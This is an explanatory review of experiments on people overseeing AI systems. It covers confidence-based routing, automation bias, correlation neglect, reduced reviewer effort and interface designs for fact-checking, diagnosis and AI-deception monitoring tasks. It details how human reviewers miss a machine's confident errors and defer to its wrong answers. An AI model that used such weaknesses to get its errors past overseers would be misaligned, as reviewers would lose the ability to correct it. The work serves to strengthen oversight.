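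Low machine confidence shows that a case is hard for the machine, but not whether a person would do better. Shi and colleagues looked at items where at most three of Sonnet's five answers agreed. When only one side was right, it was people 33 times and Sonnet 17 times on the cultural questions, but Sonnet 17 times and people 11 times on the reasoning puzzles. A single confidence threshold sends both kinds of item to people, so losses on the puzzles offset some of the gains on the cultural questions.

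On the deception tasks, the machine's confidence didn't show which cases it was likely to get wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* reports results for 39 ways of measuring or calibrating GPT-5-mini's confidence when it judged whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously in 306 transcripts. All had an AUROC of about 0.5, so the machine was as confident when wrong as when right. Giving people the cases below a confidence threshold is then effectively giving them a random sample, which helps only if people are more accurate than the machine overall. They were slightly more accurate on one of the three deception sets (83.3% against 81.7%) and less accurate on the other two.

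Routing gave the most consistent gains on factual questions. It added 1.6 points on the factual search questions in that study, the same as in Jain and colleagues' study. In Shi and colleagues' study, it raised Sonnet's accuracy from 81.2% to 86.2% on questions from the same benchmark. People can look facts up, and the 12 factual questions that people got right and GPT-5-mini got wrong were all simple enough to answer with a direct search. But Gemini already answered 89.2% of Shi and colleagues' factual questions correctly, and routing added at most 0.4 points. The gain may also shrink for other models as they get better at searching.

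Using one rule for many tasks also had a drawback. Shi and colleagues fitted each threshold on all their training data pooled. With Gemini, the fitted threshold sent people only 54 of the 3,163 test items. A more elaborate rule, which predicted each side's chance of being right from both sides' confidence, sent them none and so missed all 418 items on which people could have corrected Gemini. When fitting a rule reveals no reliable sign of where people do better, it is reasonable to leave nearly everything to the machine, but people then contribute almost nothing.

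A router that learns where people do better should avoid some of these problems. Shi and colleagues trained one, based loosely on learning to defer, with Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open-weight model whose internal activations they could read. The router used the activations produced by the question alone to predict how much better a person would do than Qwen. After training on 794 questions that both had answered, it sent 95.8% of the test questions to people. Compared with sending all of them, this gained 36 questions that Qwen got right and people would have got wrong, and lost 23 that Qwen got wrong and people would have got right, for a net gain of 13 correct answers in more than 3,000. This early test is not a fair measure of the idea's limits, because Qwen was right on only 7.9% of the factual questions and 794 examples from varied tasks is a small training set.

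Routing questions by written rules did no better. The same team gave another model, GPT-5.4-mini, descriptions of the question types on which people had beaten the machine in the earlier study, and asked it to route each new question by its content. Average accuracy over the eight datasets was about one percentage point below the machine's alone, a difference that could easily be chance, but on the cultural questions it was a clear 7 points lower. Patterns of human advantage on one collection of tasks evidently don't transfer reliably to another, so a designer needs joint data from the actual work.

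### Confident errors never reach a person

Jain and colleagues' machine made 236 errors. The threshold sent 111 of them to people and left 125 among the sentences the machine kept. Raising the threshold would have sent people more of these errors, but it would have lost more right answers than it gained, because people would also have received many sentences the machine got right. On the sentences the machine kept, people were right 82% of the time and the machine 92%, so handing over all of them would have produced about 167 fewer right answers overall.

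Dividing cases by confidence may leave in place the errors that matter most. On unsafe robot tasks, Shi and colleagues found 39 cases in which people would have correctly refused but all five of Sonnet's answers were to go ahead. The rule followed whichever side was more consistent and gave ties to the machine, so even a unanimous human committee could not have overridden Sonnet in these cases. On the robot tasks and two datasets about deceptive behaviour, this rule and both versions of the content-based router missed the same corrections, about 59% of those available from humans. On the other five datasets, the three methods jointly missed only 3% to 4%.

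Running the same model more times won't expose an error that it repeats every time. A confidence estimator trained on answers marked right or wrong may do a little better. On one set of transcripts about sabotage by AI agents, Qwen gave the same answer all five times for 62% of the items. As a measure of confidence, agreement between its answers had an AUROC of 0.56, while the trained estimator reached 0.67. Even 0.67 is far from reliable, so an organisation that needs to know how many confident errors it is accepting also needs people to audit some of the confident cases.

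### People who receive only the hard cases

Routing changes the human job even if reviewers see none of the machine's output. Jain and colleagues' figure of 71.3% came from raters who had worked through the full range of sentences, but in live use people would see only the 280 difficult ones. Their measured accuracy would drop from 81% to 71% without any change in skill, and a manager who didn't allow for this might think they had become careless.

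Reviewers may also behave differently when they see only uncertain cases. How readily people object depends on how often they meet faults, and a queue of uncertain cases can contain more faults than the full stream, or different kinds. It also lacks the easy cases that remind a reviewer what sound work looks like. The best available check is the later round, in which people rated only sentences with machine confidence of 0.75 or less. On the 280 hardest, their individual accuracy was 67.3%, still above the machine's 60.5%, so the human advantage held under at least that degree of selection.

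People may also judge a case differently if they know why they received it. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, using wildlife conservation data and an AI system that deferred its unreliable predictions to people. They varied whether people were told that the system had deferred a case and whether they saw its prediction. People were significantly more accurate when they knew about the deferral but did not see the prediction.

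The effect was useful in that experiment, but it undermines the threshold calculation. If live reviewers see a notice that the machine was unsure, a designer who sets the threshold from unaided answers is using the wrong figure for human accuracy. The notice might make reviewers accurate enough that they should handle more of the cases, or in another setting it might make them suspicious of sound items. The only way to find out is to collect human answers under the conditions of live use, with the same mix of cases and the same wording on the screen. The designer can then reset the threshold.

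## How the machine's answer changes human judgement and effort

People's unaided answers are a poor guide to how they will judge after seeing the machine's answer. Suppose a machine is wrong on 100 items and unaided people are right on 37 of them. Some people will drop a right answer after seeing the machine's wrong one. Others will notice something odd in the machine's answer and find a fault they would have missed on their own. The unaided results don't show how often either will happen.

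Shi and colleagues collected human answers with and without machine assistance, which took two forms. In one, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Gemini split the task into smaller questions, suggested answers where it was confident and left the rest to the rater. The table shows how committees of three raters did without assistance and with each form of it. The last two rows are calculated from the published percentages.

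| | Sonnet's candidate answers | Gemini's smaller questions |
|---|---|---|
| Human accuracy on all items | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Human accuracy where the model was wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Human accuracy where the model was right | up 7.3 points | up 11.5 points |
| Opportunity (only the human right) | 12.7% → 7.1% | 13.2% → 8.0% |
| Error correlation with the model (phi) | 0.39 → 0.62 | 0.41 → 0.68 |

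Overall accuracy changed by two points at most because two large changes offset each other. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of the items, and human accuracy on those items fell by 16.1 points, so people no longer corrected it on 5.6% of the whole set, or about 220 items. For Gemini, the loss was 5.3%, or about 210 items. But people were right more often on the items that the model got right. That helps if the human's answer is always the one used, but an organisation could have got those right answers from the model anyway.

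The assisted raters' errors also became much more like the model's. With Sonnet's candidate answers, phi between the committees and Sonnet rose to 0.62. Phi between Gemini and Sonnet on the test items was 0.60, so by this measure the assisted committees were no more independent of Sonnet than a second language model was. An oracle router choosing between Sonnet and the committees would have scored 78% with unaided raters but only about 72% with assisted ones.

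When Shi and colleagues used confidence to choose between an individual rater's answer and the model's, most of the gain from assisting raters disappeared on items the model got right, because the router was mostly using the model's answer there already. On items Sonnet got wrong, the combination was still 7.2 points less accurate with assisted raters than with unaided ones. The corresponding loss for Gemini was 1.7 points, which could be chance.

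These comparisons are observational, and the raters in each condition may have differed in other ways, so they don't establish that assistance caused the whole change. Shi and colleagues also classified items by answers the models had given separately, which weren't always the answers raters saw. On two datasets, the separate answers came from models that could search the web, but the assisting models could not. One of these datasets was the factual questions, where human accuracy was 26.3 points lower with Sonnet's candidates. Raters probably saw worse advice on those questions than the separate answers used to classify them.

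A person who sees the machine's answer might miss errors they would have corrected on their own. They might follow a wrong answer, treat the machine's agreement as independent confirmation, or check less carefully because the machine has already checked. These causes can occur together, but they have different remedies.

### Following the machine when it is wrong

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to act on wrong advice, which psychologists call an error of commission. It can also lead a reviewer to overlook a fault because the machine didn't flag it, which is an error of omission. Errors of omission are harder to notice because nothing on the screen draws attention to the fault.

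In Shi and colleagues' robot tasks, assisted raters let more safe plans go ahead but also more unsafe ones, which is the kind of loss that matters most in oversight. Unaided committees correctly refused 89.7% of the unsafe plans that were set out in detail. This fell to 81.2% with Sonnet's candidates and to 84.9% with Gemini's smaller questions.

Such results don't show whether people defer to machines in particular or to any answer they are shown. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, separated these possibilities by changing only the stated source of the answer. They showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, and randomly told them that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI grading system. The teachers also saw a list of which of the student's five answers were right, so they could easily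 work out the correct mark. It was 8 for some teachers, so the suggestion was too harsh, and 2 for others, so it was too lenient.

When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers' own marks were off by an average of 1.4 points if they thought the suggestion came from a colleague, and 1.6 points if they thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, the difference was 0.3 points, or 22%. When the suggestion was too lenient, its supposed source made no reliable difference.

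In oversight terms, a harsh mark is a false alarm and a lenient one is a missed fault. The AI label made teachers worse at correcting the machine's false alarms, but not detectably worse at catching the faults it missed. The label also accounted for the smaller part of the problem. Teachers who thought they were checking a colleague's mark still left a gap of 1.4 points when the suggested mark was only 3 points out, and much of the influence may therefore have come from seeing any mark at all.

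The effect of the label was clearest among teachers who were younger, had higher degrees or felt confident with technology, although the differences between groups are uncertain. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to how able and responsible the teachers thought the AI grader was. That explanation is less certain than the main result, because the teachers rated the AI after they had marked the work, and on average they rated it as less able than a human colleague.

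Professional knowledge doesn't reliably protect people from a machine's errors either. DHInsights reports an experiment by Aranzazu Viñas and her team in which an AI system sorted patients by how sensitive they were to a treatment. Doctors didn't notice that the treatment was useless, even though they could see that treated and untreated patients healed equally often. They were no better at spotting the AI's mistakes than the lay people in an earlier study.

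### Counting the same evidence twice

Even a careful reviewer who doesn't simply give in to the machine can misread its agreement. Suppose 1 person in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and a machine each flag 70% of ill patients and 1% of healthy ones. One flag alone means a 6.5% chance of disease. If the doctor and the machine rely on separate evidence, flags from both mean an 83% chance. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) uses these figures to show how much a second opinion can add.

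Now suppose the doctor and the machine both react to the same shadows on X-rays and always flag the same patients. The machine's flag then adds no information, and the chance of disease is still 6.5%. A doctor who treats the two flags as separate evidence will believe it is 83%. This mistake of treating sources that share evidence as if they were independent is called correlation neglect.

Amin and colleagues built a model of what happens when people do this. It starts from an identity that holds for any way of misusing advice, under common measures of error such as squared error:

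reduction in the human's error = value of the machine's information − behavioural penalty

The value of the machine's advice is how much a perfect reasoner would gain by adding the machine's information to what the human already knows. The penalty is the average distance, in the same units, between the perfect reasoner's decision and the human's actual decision. Advice does harm when the penalty is larger than the value.

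To see when that happens, Amin and colleagues imagine a person estimating a number, such as how many hours a repair will take. The person and the machine each see some clues from a common pool and average them. The overlap coefficient λ (lambda) is the share of the machine's clues that the person already has:

λ = clues that both have ÷ all the machine's clues

Strength is measured by precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. The starting expectation has precision τ₀, the human's clues have τ_H and the machine's have τ_A. The human knows all three figures and makes only one mistake, which is to treat the machine's estimate as independent of her own. The expected squared errors are then:

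human alone = 1 ÷ (τ₀ + τ_H)

machine alone = 1 ÷ (τ₀ + τ_A)

human with machine = 1 ÷ T + 2λτ_A ÷ T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The term 1 ÷ T is the error she would have if all the machine's clues were new to her. The other term is the extra error from overlap between her clues and the machine's. Part of that error is unavoidable, because shared clues give her less new information, and part comes from counting them twice.

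#### A case where good advice does harm

Suppose that the human has 10 clues, each with a precision of 0.1, so τ_H is 1, and that τ₀ is also 1. The machine has 3 clues of the same quality, 2 of which the human also has, so τ_A is 0.3 and λ is two-thirds.

| | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Machine alone | 0.7692 |
| Human alone | 0.5000 |
| Human who uses the machine's estimate perfectly | 0.4906 |
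| Human who treats it as independent | 0.5104 |

The machine's estimate includes a clue she lacks, so a perfect reasoner would gain 0.0094 from it. She does 0.0198 worse than that because she misuses the estimate, which leaves her 0.0104 worse off than if she had never seen it. She counts the two shared clues twice, so she acts as if she had 13 clues instead of 11 and moves too far from her starting expectation. She should give the machine's estimate an eighth of the weight of her own, but she gives it three-tenths.

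The harm here is only about 2%, but it grows as the machine's clues overlap more with hers. If the machine had exactly the same 10 clues as she does, her error would rise by 11%, from 0.500 to 0.556.

#### Low, intermediate and high overlap

Comparing the three errors shows who should decide. If less than half of the machine's information is redundant, even a weak machine helps the human. If more than half is redundant, the machine helps only once its precision passes a threshold:

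τ_A > (τ₀ + τ_H) × (2λ − 1)

In the example, the machine's precision of 0.3 is well below the threshold of 0.67. At a still higher precision, the machine alone becomes more accurate than the assisted human, because she keeps diluting good estimates with double-counted ones. The next table gives the ranges for the three values of λ that Amin and colleagues plot, with τ₀ and τ_H both set to 1.

| Overlap λ | Human alone is best | Human with machine is best | Machine alone is best |
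|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 (low) | Never | τ_A below 1.55 | τ_A above 1.55 |
| 0.67 (intermediate) | τ_A below 0.68 | τ_A from 0.68 to 1.10 | τ_A above 1.10 |
| 0.85 (high) | τ_A below 1 | Never | τ_A above 1 |

Complementarity is possible at some level of machine precision only if λ is below ½ + τ_H ÷ [2(τ₀ + τ_H)], which is 0.75 here. Above that, the organisation should use whichever of the two is better on its own. At intermediate overlap, advice helps only within a narrow range of machine precision. It starts to help when the machine is 30% less precise than the person, and by the time the machine is 15% more precise, it should decide alone.

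A person who perfectly combined their own judgement with the machine's answer would always add something, so in this model the only reason to leave the decision to the machine is that people misuse its answer. Amin and colleagues conclude that if machines improve while people keep using them the same way, the machine alone eventually does best. They argue that overlap stays roughly constant as machines improve, provided the machines keep using the same kind of evidence. New evidence, for example from an additional sensor, could change the overlap.

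The model is more useful for deciding what to measure than for setting thresholds. It deals with numerical estimates with normally distributed errors, and it assumes that people know exactly how reliable the machine is. Amin and colleagues leave measuring λ in real tasks to later work.

### Giving the machine too little weight

Radiologists misjudged both the overlap and the machine's reliability in an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). The experiment had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients. Each radiologist worked under four conditions: with the image alone, with an AI system's probabilities for each disease, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI system hadn't seen the clinical history. The combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists served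 as the correct answer.

The AI system was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their diagnoses towards its own but didn't make them more accurate on average. Their diagnoses improved when the AI was very confident and got worse when it was uncertain. Seeing the predictions also helped radiologists who were unsure of themselves and made confident radiologists less accurate. Giving radiologists the patient's clinical history did improve their accuracy, so they had useful information that the AI lacked.

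A statistical model of the radiologists' judgements pointed to two mistakes. They gave the AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own readings, a form of under-reliance that the paper calls automation neglect. They also treated the predictions and their own readings as independent, although both came largely from the same image. The paper proves that the first mistake can't do harm by itself, since someone who moves only part of the way towards good information still gains from it. The second mistake must therefore be present where the AI's advice made diagnoses worse.

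The two mistakes can partly offset each other. In the repair example, the person would have done better to trust the machine less than its precision seemed to justify. Training that only raised the radiologists' trust in the AI could therefore make them double-count the X-ray even more confidently. Based on how the radiologists behaved, Agarwal and colleagues calculated that most cases should go to either the radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction.

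A second experiment found under-reliance with a different cause. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) asked 1,501 people to judge 30 statements each, most of them true, with the help of probabilities from GPT-4o. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities and told participants so. Participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as if they had copied the AI (73.3%).

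Although the totals were similar, the value of participants' judgement depended on how confident the AI was. When the AI gave a statement a 50% chance of being true, participants were right on 62%, so they added information. When it put the chance below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to copy it. They overrated their own research. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. The radiologists, by contrast, had underrated the AI. Telling people how accurate a machine is may help in the radiologists' case, but it probably won't help someone who already believes the figure and thinks they know better.

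A group can show both under-reliance and over-reliance. A person can reject too much good advice overall and still accept the machine's errors in the cases where it looks most convincing. Average trust is therefore a poor indicator of whether people catch the errors that matter, and an organisation has to examine the cases where the machine was right separately from those where it was wrong.

### Looking less carefully

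The machine's answer can also change how much evidence the human gathers before judging. In the fact-checking experiment, people spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance. Other measures of effort, such as whether people looked at outside sources, showed a similar pattern.

Spending less time on cases where the machine is confident is often sensible. If its confidence is well calibrated, people's time is better spent on doubtful statements than on ones that are almost certainly true. The researchers estimated that the reduced effort made people's own information only slightly less precise. But the participants earned a bonus for each right answer and had been told that they could trust the AI's probabilities. If a machine is overconfident, people who work this way give less attention to its confident errors, which routing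 by confidence also leaves unreviewed.

Economists disagree about how much machine assessments reduce human effort. Agarwal and colleagues summarise one group of studies, including Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's 2022 work on recruiters, as finding that precise assessments can reduce effort so much that it is better to disclose less of what the machine knows. Dell'Acqua described the problem as "falling asleep at the wheel". In Agarwal and colleagues' own experiment, full disclosure was still best for every case that a person decided. Both conclusions may be right for their settings, since the best level of disclosure depends on how much a person's own effort can add to the machine's information.

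Reduced human effort matters most when an organisation predicts the combined miss rate by multiplying the separate rates of two checks. Suppose a person working alone misses 20% of faults, a machine misses 10%, their errors are unrelated, and either can stop an item. Together they should miss 2%. If the person relaxes because the machine has already checked everything, and now misses 40%, the pair misses 4%. This is still better than either alone, but twice as many faults get through as the designer expected.

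The result is worse if the person relaxes mainly on items that the machine has passed, because these include every fault the machine missed. If the person catches only 3 in 10 of those faults, rather than the 8 in 10 that the designer forecast, the pair misses 7% of all faults. Testing the person's skill without the machine would not reveal this decline.

Reduced effort probably doesn't explain all the lost corrections in Shi and colleagues' study, because some assisted raters took considerably longer over each item without a consistent gain in accuracy. Reading the machine's suggestions takes time, and a person can spend that time understanding an answer without looking for reasons it might be wrong.

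### Average results across many experiments

These mechanisms would matter less if people usually combined their own judgement with the machine's well. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper expressed differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores in standard deviations.

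In the review, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the review provides evidence mainly about assistance and little about routing or fixed rules.

The relative skill of the two sides made the largest difference. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One experiment in the review, which used the same design for several tasks, illustrates both outcomes:

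| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds in images | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. In the hotel review task, people had little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject. If they are right, this is a problem for oversight, because people are least able to recognise a machine's mistakes on tasks where it is better than they are, which are also the tasks where they most want its help.

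The type of task also mattered. Combinations lost 0.27 when the task was to choose among fixed options, as it is in most reviewing. They gained 0.19 when the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, although that gain could be due to chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

The size of the loss is somewhat uncertain. Results varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular arrangement. The baseline is also slightly too high, because whichever side scored higher in an experiment was probably partly lucky. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the review found no overall loss or gain in the studies from 2022 and 2023 taken alone. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, which reanalysed the same papers, found that most experiments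 never told people whether their answers had been right, so participants had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable.

A newer analysis nevertheless reached much the same result for generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and code 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them outside the earlier review. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the results included a measurement of the AI alone, and in these the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35. Better models have evidently not removed the problem, and they may make it worse because the AI will more often be the stronger of the two.

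Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the work. The researchers treat this as a lead, because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The automated method could also have introduced errors. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, and the larger audit was done by a second AI agent, which might repeat the first one's mistakes.

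### Who takes the blame

The person who makes the final decision is usually also responsible for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over the system. Just as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash, this person protects the system and the organisation behind it by absorbing the blame.

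The way reviewers are blamed for errors can encourage them to defer to the machine even when the evidence favours their own judgement, which can lead to more errors. A radiologist who wrongly overrules an AI system known to be more accurate than most radiologists has to explain why, while one who accepts a wrong answer from the system can point to its record.

Reviewers may also think that the machine shares responsibility for the decision. Goulas and colleagues linked the harsh marks that teachers left in place partly to a belief that the AI grader was accountable for them. An organisation that holds the teacher responsible would disagree.

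Holding a reviewer to account is fair only if they had the time, evidence and authority to decide differently. The paid testers who approved dangerous commands after 50 or more permission prompts had the authority, but they probably weren't still reading. In the records of a real incident, each approval would appear as a human decision. An investigator who sees only that somebody clicked "approve" can't tell whether that person skipped the check, counted the machine's agreement as a second opinion, or read everything and believed a convincing wrong answer.

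## What to show the human: verdict, evidence or alternatives

Machine assistance will influence reviewers, but organisations can choose what reviewers see. A fact-checking system, for example, could show its verdict, its reasoning, the sources it found or several possible answers. To compare these options, a designer can measure how accurate reviewers are with each one, separately for cases the machine gets right and cases it gets wrong.

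If the person's answer replaces the machine's, these two figures determine the opportunity and the risk, and the gain is the difference between them. Where the machine alone would be right on a share p of the cases,

gain over the machine = (1 − p) × human accuracy where the machine is wrong − p × human error rate where the machine is right

Assistance can raise the gain through either term, but only a rise in the first means that people catch more of the machine's errors.

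### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of assistance with no assistance, using a separate group of about 70 raters for each. The results below cover the 280 sentences on which their fact-checking system had low confidence. The system was less accurate than unaided people on these sentences, so its help could easily have lowered people's accuracy.

The system's full output had five parts:

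- search results, with a short extract from each page
- evidence, a numbered list of word-for-word quotations with links
- reasoning about each claim in the sentence
- verdicts
- a confidence figure.

Eight groups saw different selections of these parts. A ninth saw two write-ups arguing for opposite verdicts, a simple form of debate. The table shows the average accuracy of individual raters in five of the ten groups.

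| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Machine right (169) | Machine wrong (111) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two opposing write-ups | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

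The 45% figure is calculated from the other figures in its row. One chart caption in the paper gives unaided accuracy as 69.3%, but 67.3% fits the rest of the results.

An unaided rater would correct about 68 of the machine's 111 errors. A rater shown search results and quotations would correct about 71, a difference that could be due to chance, and one also shown the machine's reasoning and verdicts would correct about 50. Raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts kept more of the machine's right answers than any other group in the table, but they missed so many of its errors that their overall accuracy was not significantly better than unaided raters'.

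Search results combined with quotations were the only form of assistance that significantly raised overall accuracy. They helped where the machine was right and did no detectable harm where it was wrong. Search results alone took raters the longest to work through and had no clear effect, so the machine probably helped by picking out the relevant passages. A program had checked that every quotation matched its source, so raters could trust the wording even if they doubted the website. Jain and colleagues point out that the machine may have found good evidence but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. In that case, a rater who sees only the evidence can still reach the right conclusion.

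The result is less secure than its p-value of 0.023 suggests, because it was one of nine comparisons. With that many, chance alone would produce at least one p-value that low in up to about one experiment in five. When the researchers repeated the comparison with raters who could earn a bonus, the quotations again did better (72.4% against 68.9%), but the difference wasn't significant.

The bonus doubled a rater's hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy, so the experiment also tested whether people over-rely on the machine because they don't try hard enough. Unaided raters judged 67.1% of the machine's errors correctly when they could earn the bonus, and 61.4% when they couldn't. But raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on those errors than unaided raters offered the same bonus, so a lack of effort can't explain all of the harm.

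Jain and colleagues tested what evidence could add to routing by collecting more ratings from people who were shown search results and quotations, enough for a majority vote on each sentence. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, compared with 71.3% for the unaided majority in the first experiment. This gain of about 37 sentences raised overall accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%.

The evidence may account for only part of that two-point gain. The researchers opened this round to people who had taken part before, while the 89.3% came from newcomers. In a later wave, practised raters achieved half of the gain without assistance, and quotations no longer gave a clear benefit.

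### Several possible answers

When a model has low confidence in its first answer, its second may be correct. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested whether people could pick out the correct answer when shown both. For questions on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence, 46 people were given its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, to help them answer.

On the 122 test questions, individual accuracy rose from 28.4% without assistance to 38.3% with the two answers. It rose from 43.5% to 60.9% on questions the model got right and from 19.3% to 24.6% on those it got wrong, though the second increase could be due to chance. The average assisted person correctly answered about 19 of the 76 questions the model got wrong, but missed about 18 of the 46 it got right, so using that person's answers instead of the model's would have added about one correct answer.

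*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* describes this pattern as over-reliance, because people adopted the model's suggestion 61% of the time when it was wrong. But their accuracy on those questions was no lower than unaided people's. On this evidence, the two answers mostly failed to help with the model's errors. That is a milder problem than the loss of corrections Jain and colleagues found when they showed verdicts with reasoning.

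The average conceals some harm. The researchers compared which of the 191 low-confidence questions the majority got right with and without assistance. On 15, both suggestions were wrong and so was the assisted majority, although the unaided majority had been right. Eight of these were factual search questions. On another 18, the assisted majority found the right answer even though both suggestions were wrong, often because one was close enough to be easily corrected.

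Suggestions helped most when they made an answer easier to check. On questions about a long story, for example, people could use a suggested answer to work out which passage to look for. On tedious problems, people tended to use a suggestion to avoid the work. They also seemed to favour whichever answer came first, and sometimes ignored a correct second one.

Shi and colleagues shuffled Sonnet's candidate answers, which should remove any advantage of coming first, and hid the model's ranking and confidence. People still rarely found a correct alternative when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong. Among raters who picked one of the listed candidates, only 11% chose the right one on the deception questions and 16% on the questions about which chatbot reply a user preferred. Picking at random from three candidates would have succeeded a third of the time.

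Raters must therefore have found Sonnet's preferred answer more convincing for some other reason. Sonnet may have written a better case for the answer it favoured. The wrong answer may also have been one that both people and the model tend to choose, since their errors overlapped even without assistance. Rewriting the explanations might help with the first problem but not the second.

Showing three candidate answers also did more harm than showing two. In the two-answer experiment, unaided people were right on only 19.3% of the questions the model got wrong, so their accuracy had less room to fall than that of Shi and colleagues' committees, which were right on more than a third. Shi and colleagues' study also included errors that Sonnet made with high confidence, and a list of alternatives may be less likely to contain the right answer in those cases.

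### Answering before seeing the advice

People who have already committed to an answer may be harder to sway. Asking people for their own answer before showing them the machine's is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people have to think a case through before they can accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance compared with explaining the AI's recommendations. However, people tended to trust and like a system less when its design helped them perform better. The benefit was largest for people who enjoy demanding thinking, so it may be small for the reviewers who most need it.

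A medical trial found no such benefit. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in tests, but had arranged for its accuracy to fall from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60% on the next ten, 50% on the third ten and zero on the last ten.

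Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The others listened, gave their own answer, then saw the AI's and could change their minds. Average accuracy across both groups fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, participants who answered before seeing the AI's answer were right on 52% of the recordings, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer before listening.

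That gap probably overstates the harm of answering first. With 24 people in each group and large differences between individuals, a gap this large in a single block could easily be due to chance. Every participant also went through the blocks in the same order, and in the last block the researchers paired each sound with an image from a different recording as an extra warning sign, so nobody can tell how much of the final drop came from the AI's errors and how much from the mismatched images.

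In the group that answered first, initial answers stayed about equally accurate from the first block to the last, while final answers got worse. Participants were giving up correct answers they had already written down. They also became less confident in their initial answers. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who kept disagreeing with a supposedly excellent AI began to doubt themselves instead of the AI. Only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable.

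*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites similar evidence from a 2014 trial by Sherbino and colleagues, in which cognitive forcing did not reduce diagnostic errors among medical students.

These findings don't directly contradict *To Trust or to Think*. That study compared cognitive forcing with explanations, which can increase over-reliance, whereas the heart-sound trial compared it with just a "normal" or "abnormal" answer shown earlier. The claim of 96% accuracy may also have given participants an unusually strong reason to give up their own answers.

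An organisation that collects initial answers doesn't have to use the revised ones. In the heart-sound trial, the initial answers were more accurate than the revised ones once the AI began to fail. Initial answers could go into a fixed rule or a router, both of which work best with independent judgements. Software could also count how often they disagree with the machine. In the trial, a sharp rise in disagreement would probably have revealed the AI's failure, which few participants noticed.

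### Explanations and confidence figures

Experiments have mostly failed to confirm what designers often hope when they add an explanation, that people will notice when it doesn't support the verdict. Shi and colleagues cite 2021 work by Bansal and colleagues as evidence that explanations can make people more willing to accept a recommendation even when it is wrong. According to Jain and colleagues' review, Schmitt and colleagues' 2024 study of disinformation found that written explanations improved non-experts' accuracy but led them to trust the AI blindly when it was wrong.

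Explanations and verdicts come from the same machine, so a wrong verdict usually arrives with reasons that support it. The better the machine writes, the more convincing those reasons are likely to be. The reader can check a quotation, however, by comparing it with its source outside the machine.

One response is to explain the case for more than one answer. Jain and colleagues report that such contrasting explanations reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance in work by Bansal and colleagues and in a 2023 fact-checking study by Si and colleagues. Similarly, raters given Jain and colleagues' own opposing write-ups did no worse than unaided raters where the machine was wrong, but gained nothing where it was right. The write-ups were twice as long as the next longest form of assistance, so some raters may have ignored them.

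Low confidence figures, which should tell people to be careful, clearly didn't prevent the machine's wrong verdicts from misleading raters. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, the figure was never above 62%, and the researchers had told raters to read it as the approximate chance that the verdict was right. Raters who saw a verdict with its confidence figure still did significantly worse on the machine's errors than unaided raters. Those who saw the verdict alone also did worse, by an amount that just missed statistical significance, so the figure may not have added to the harm.

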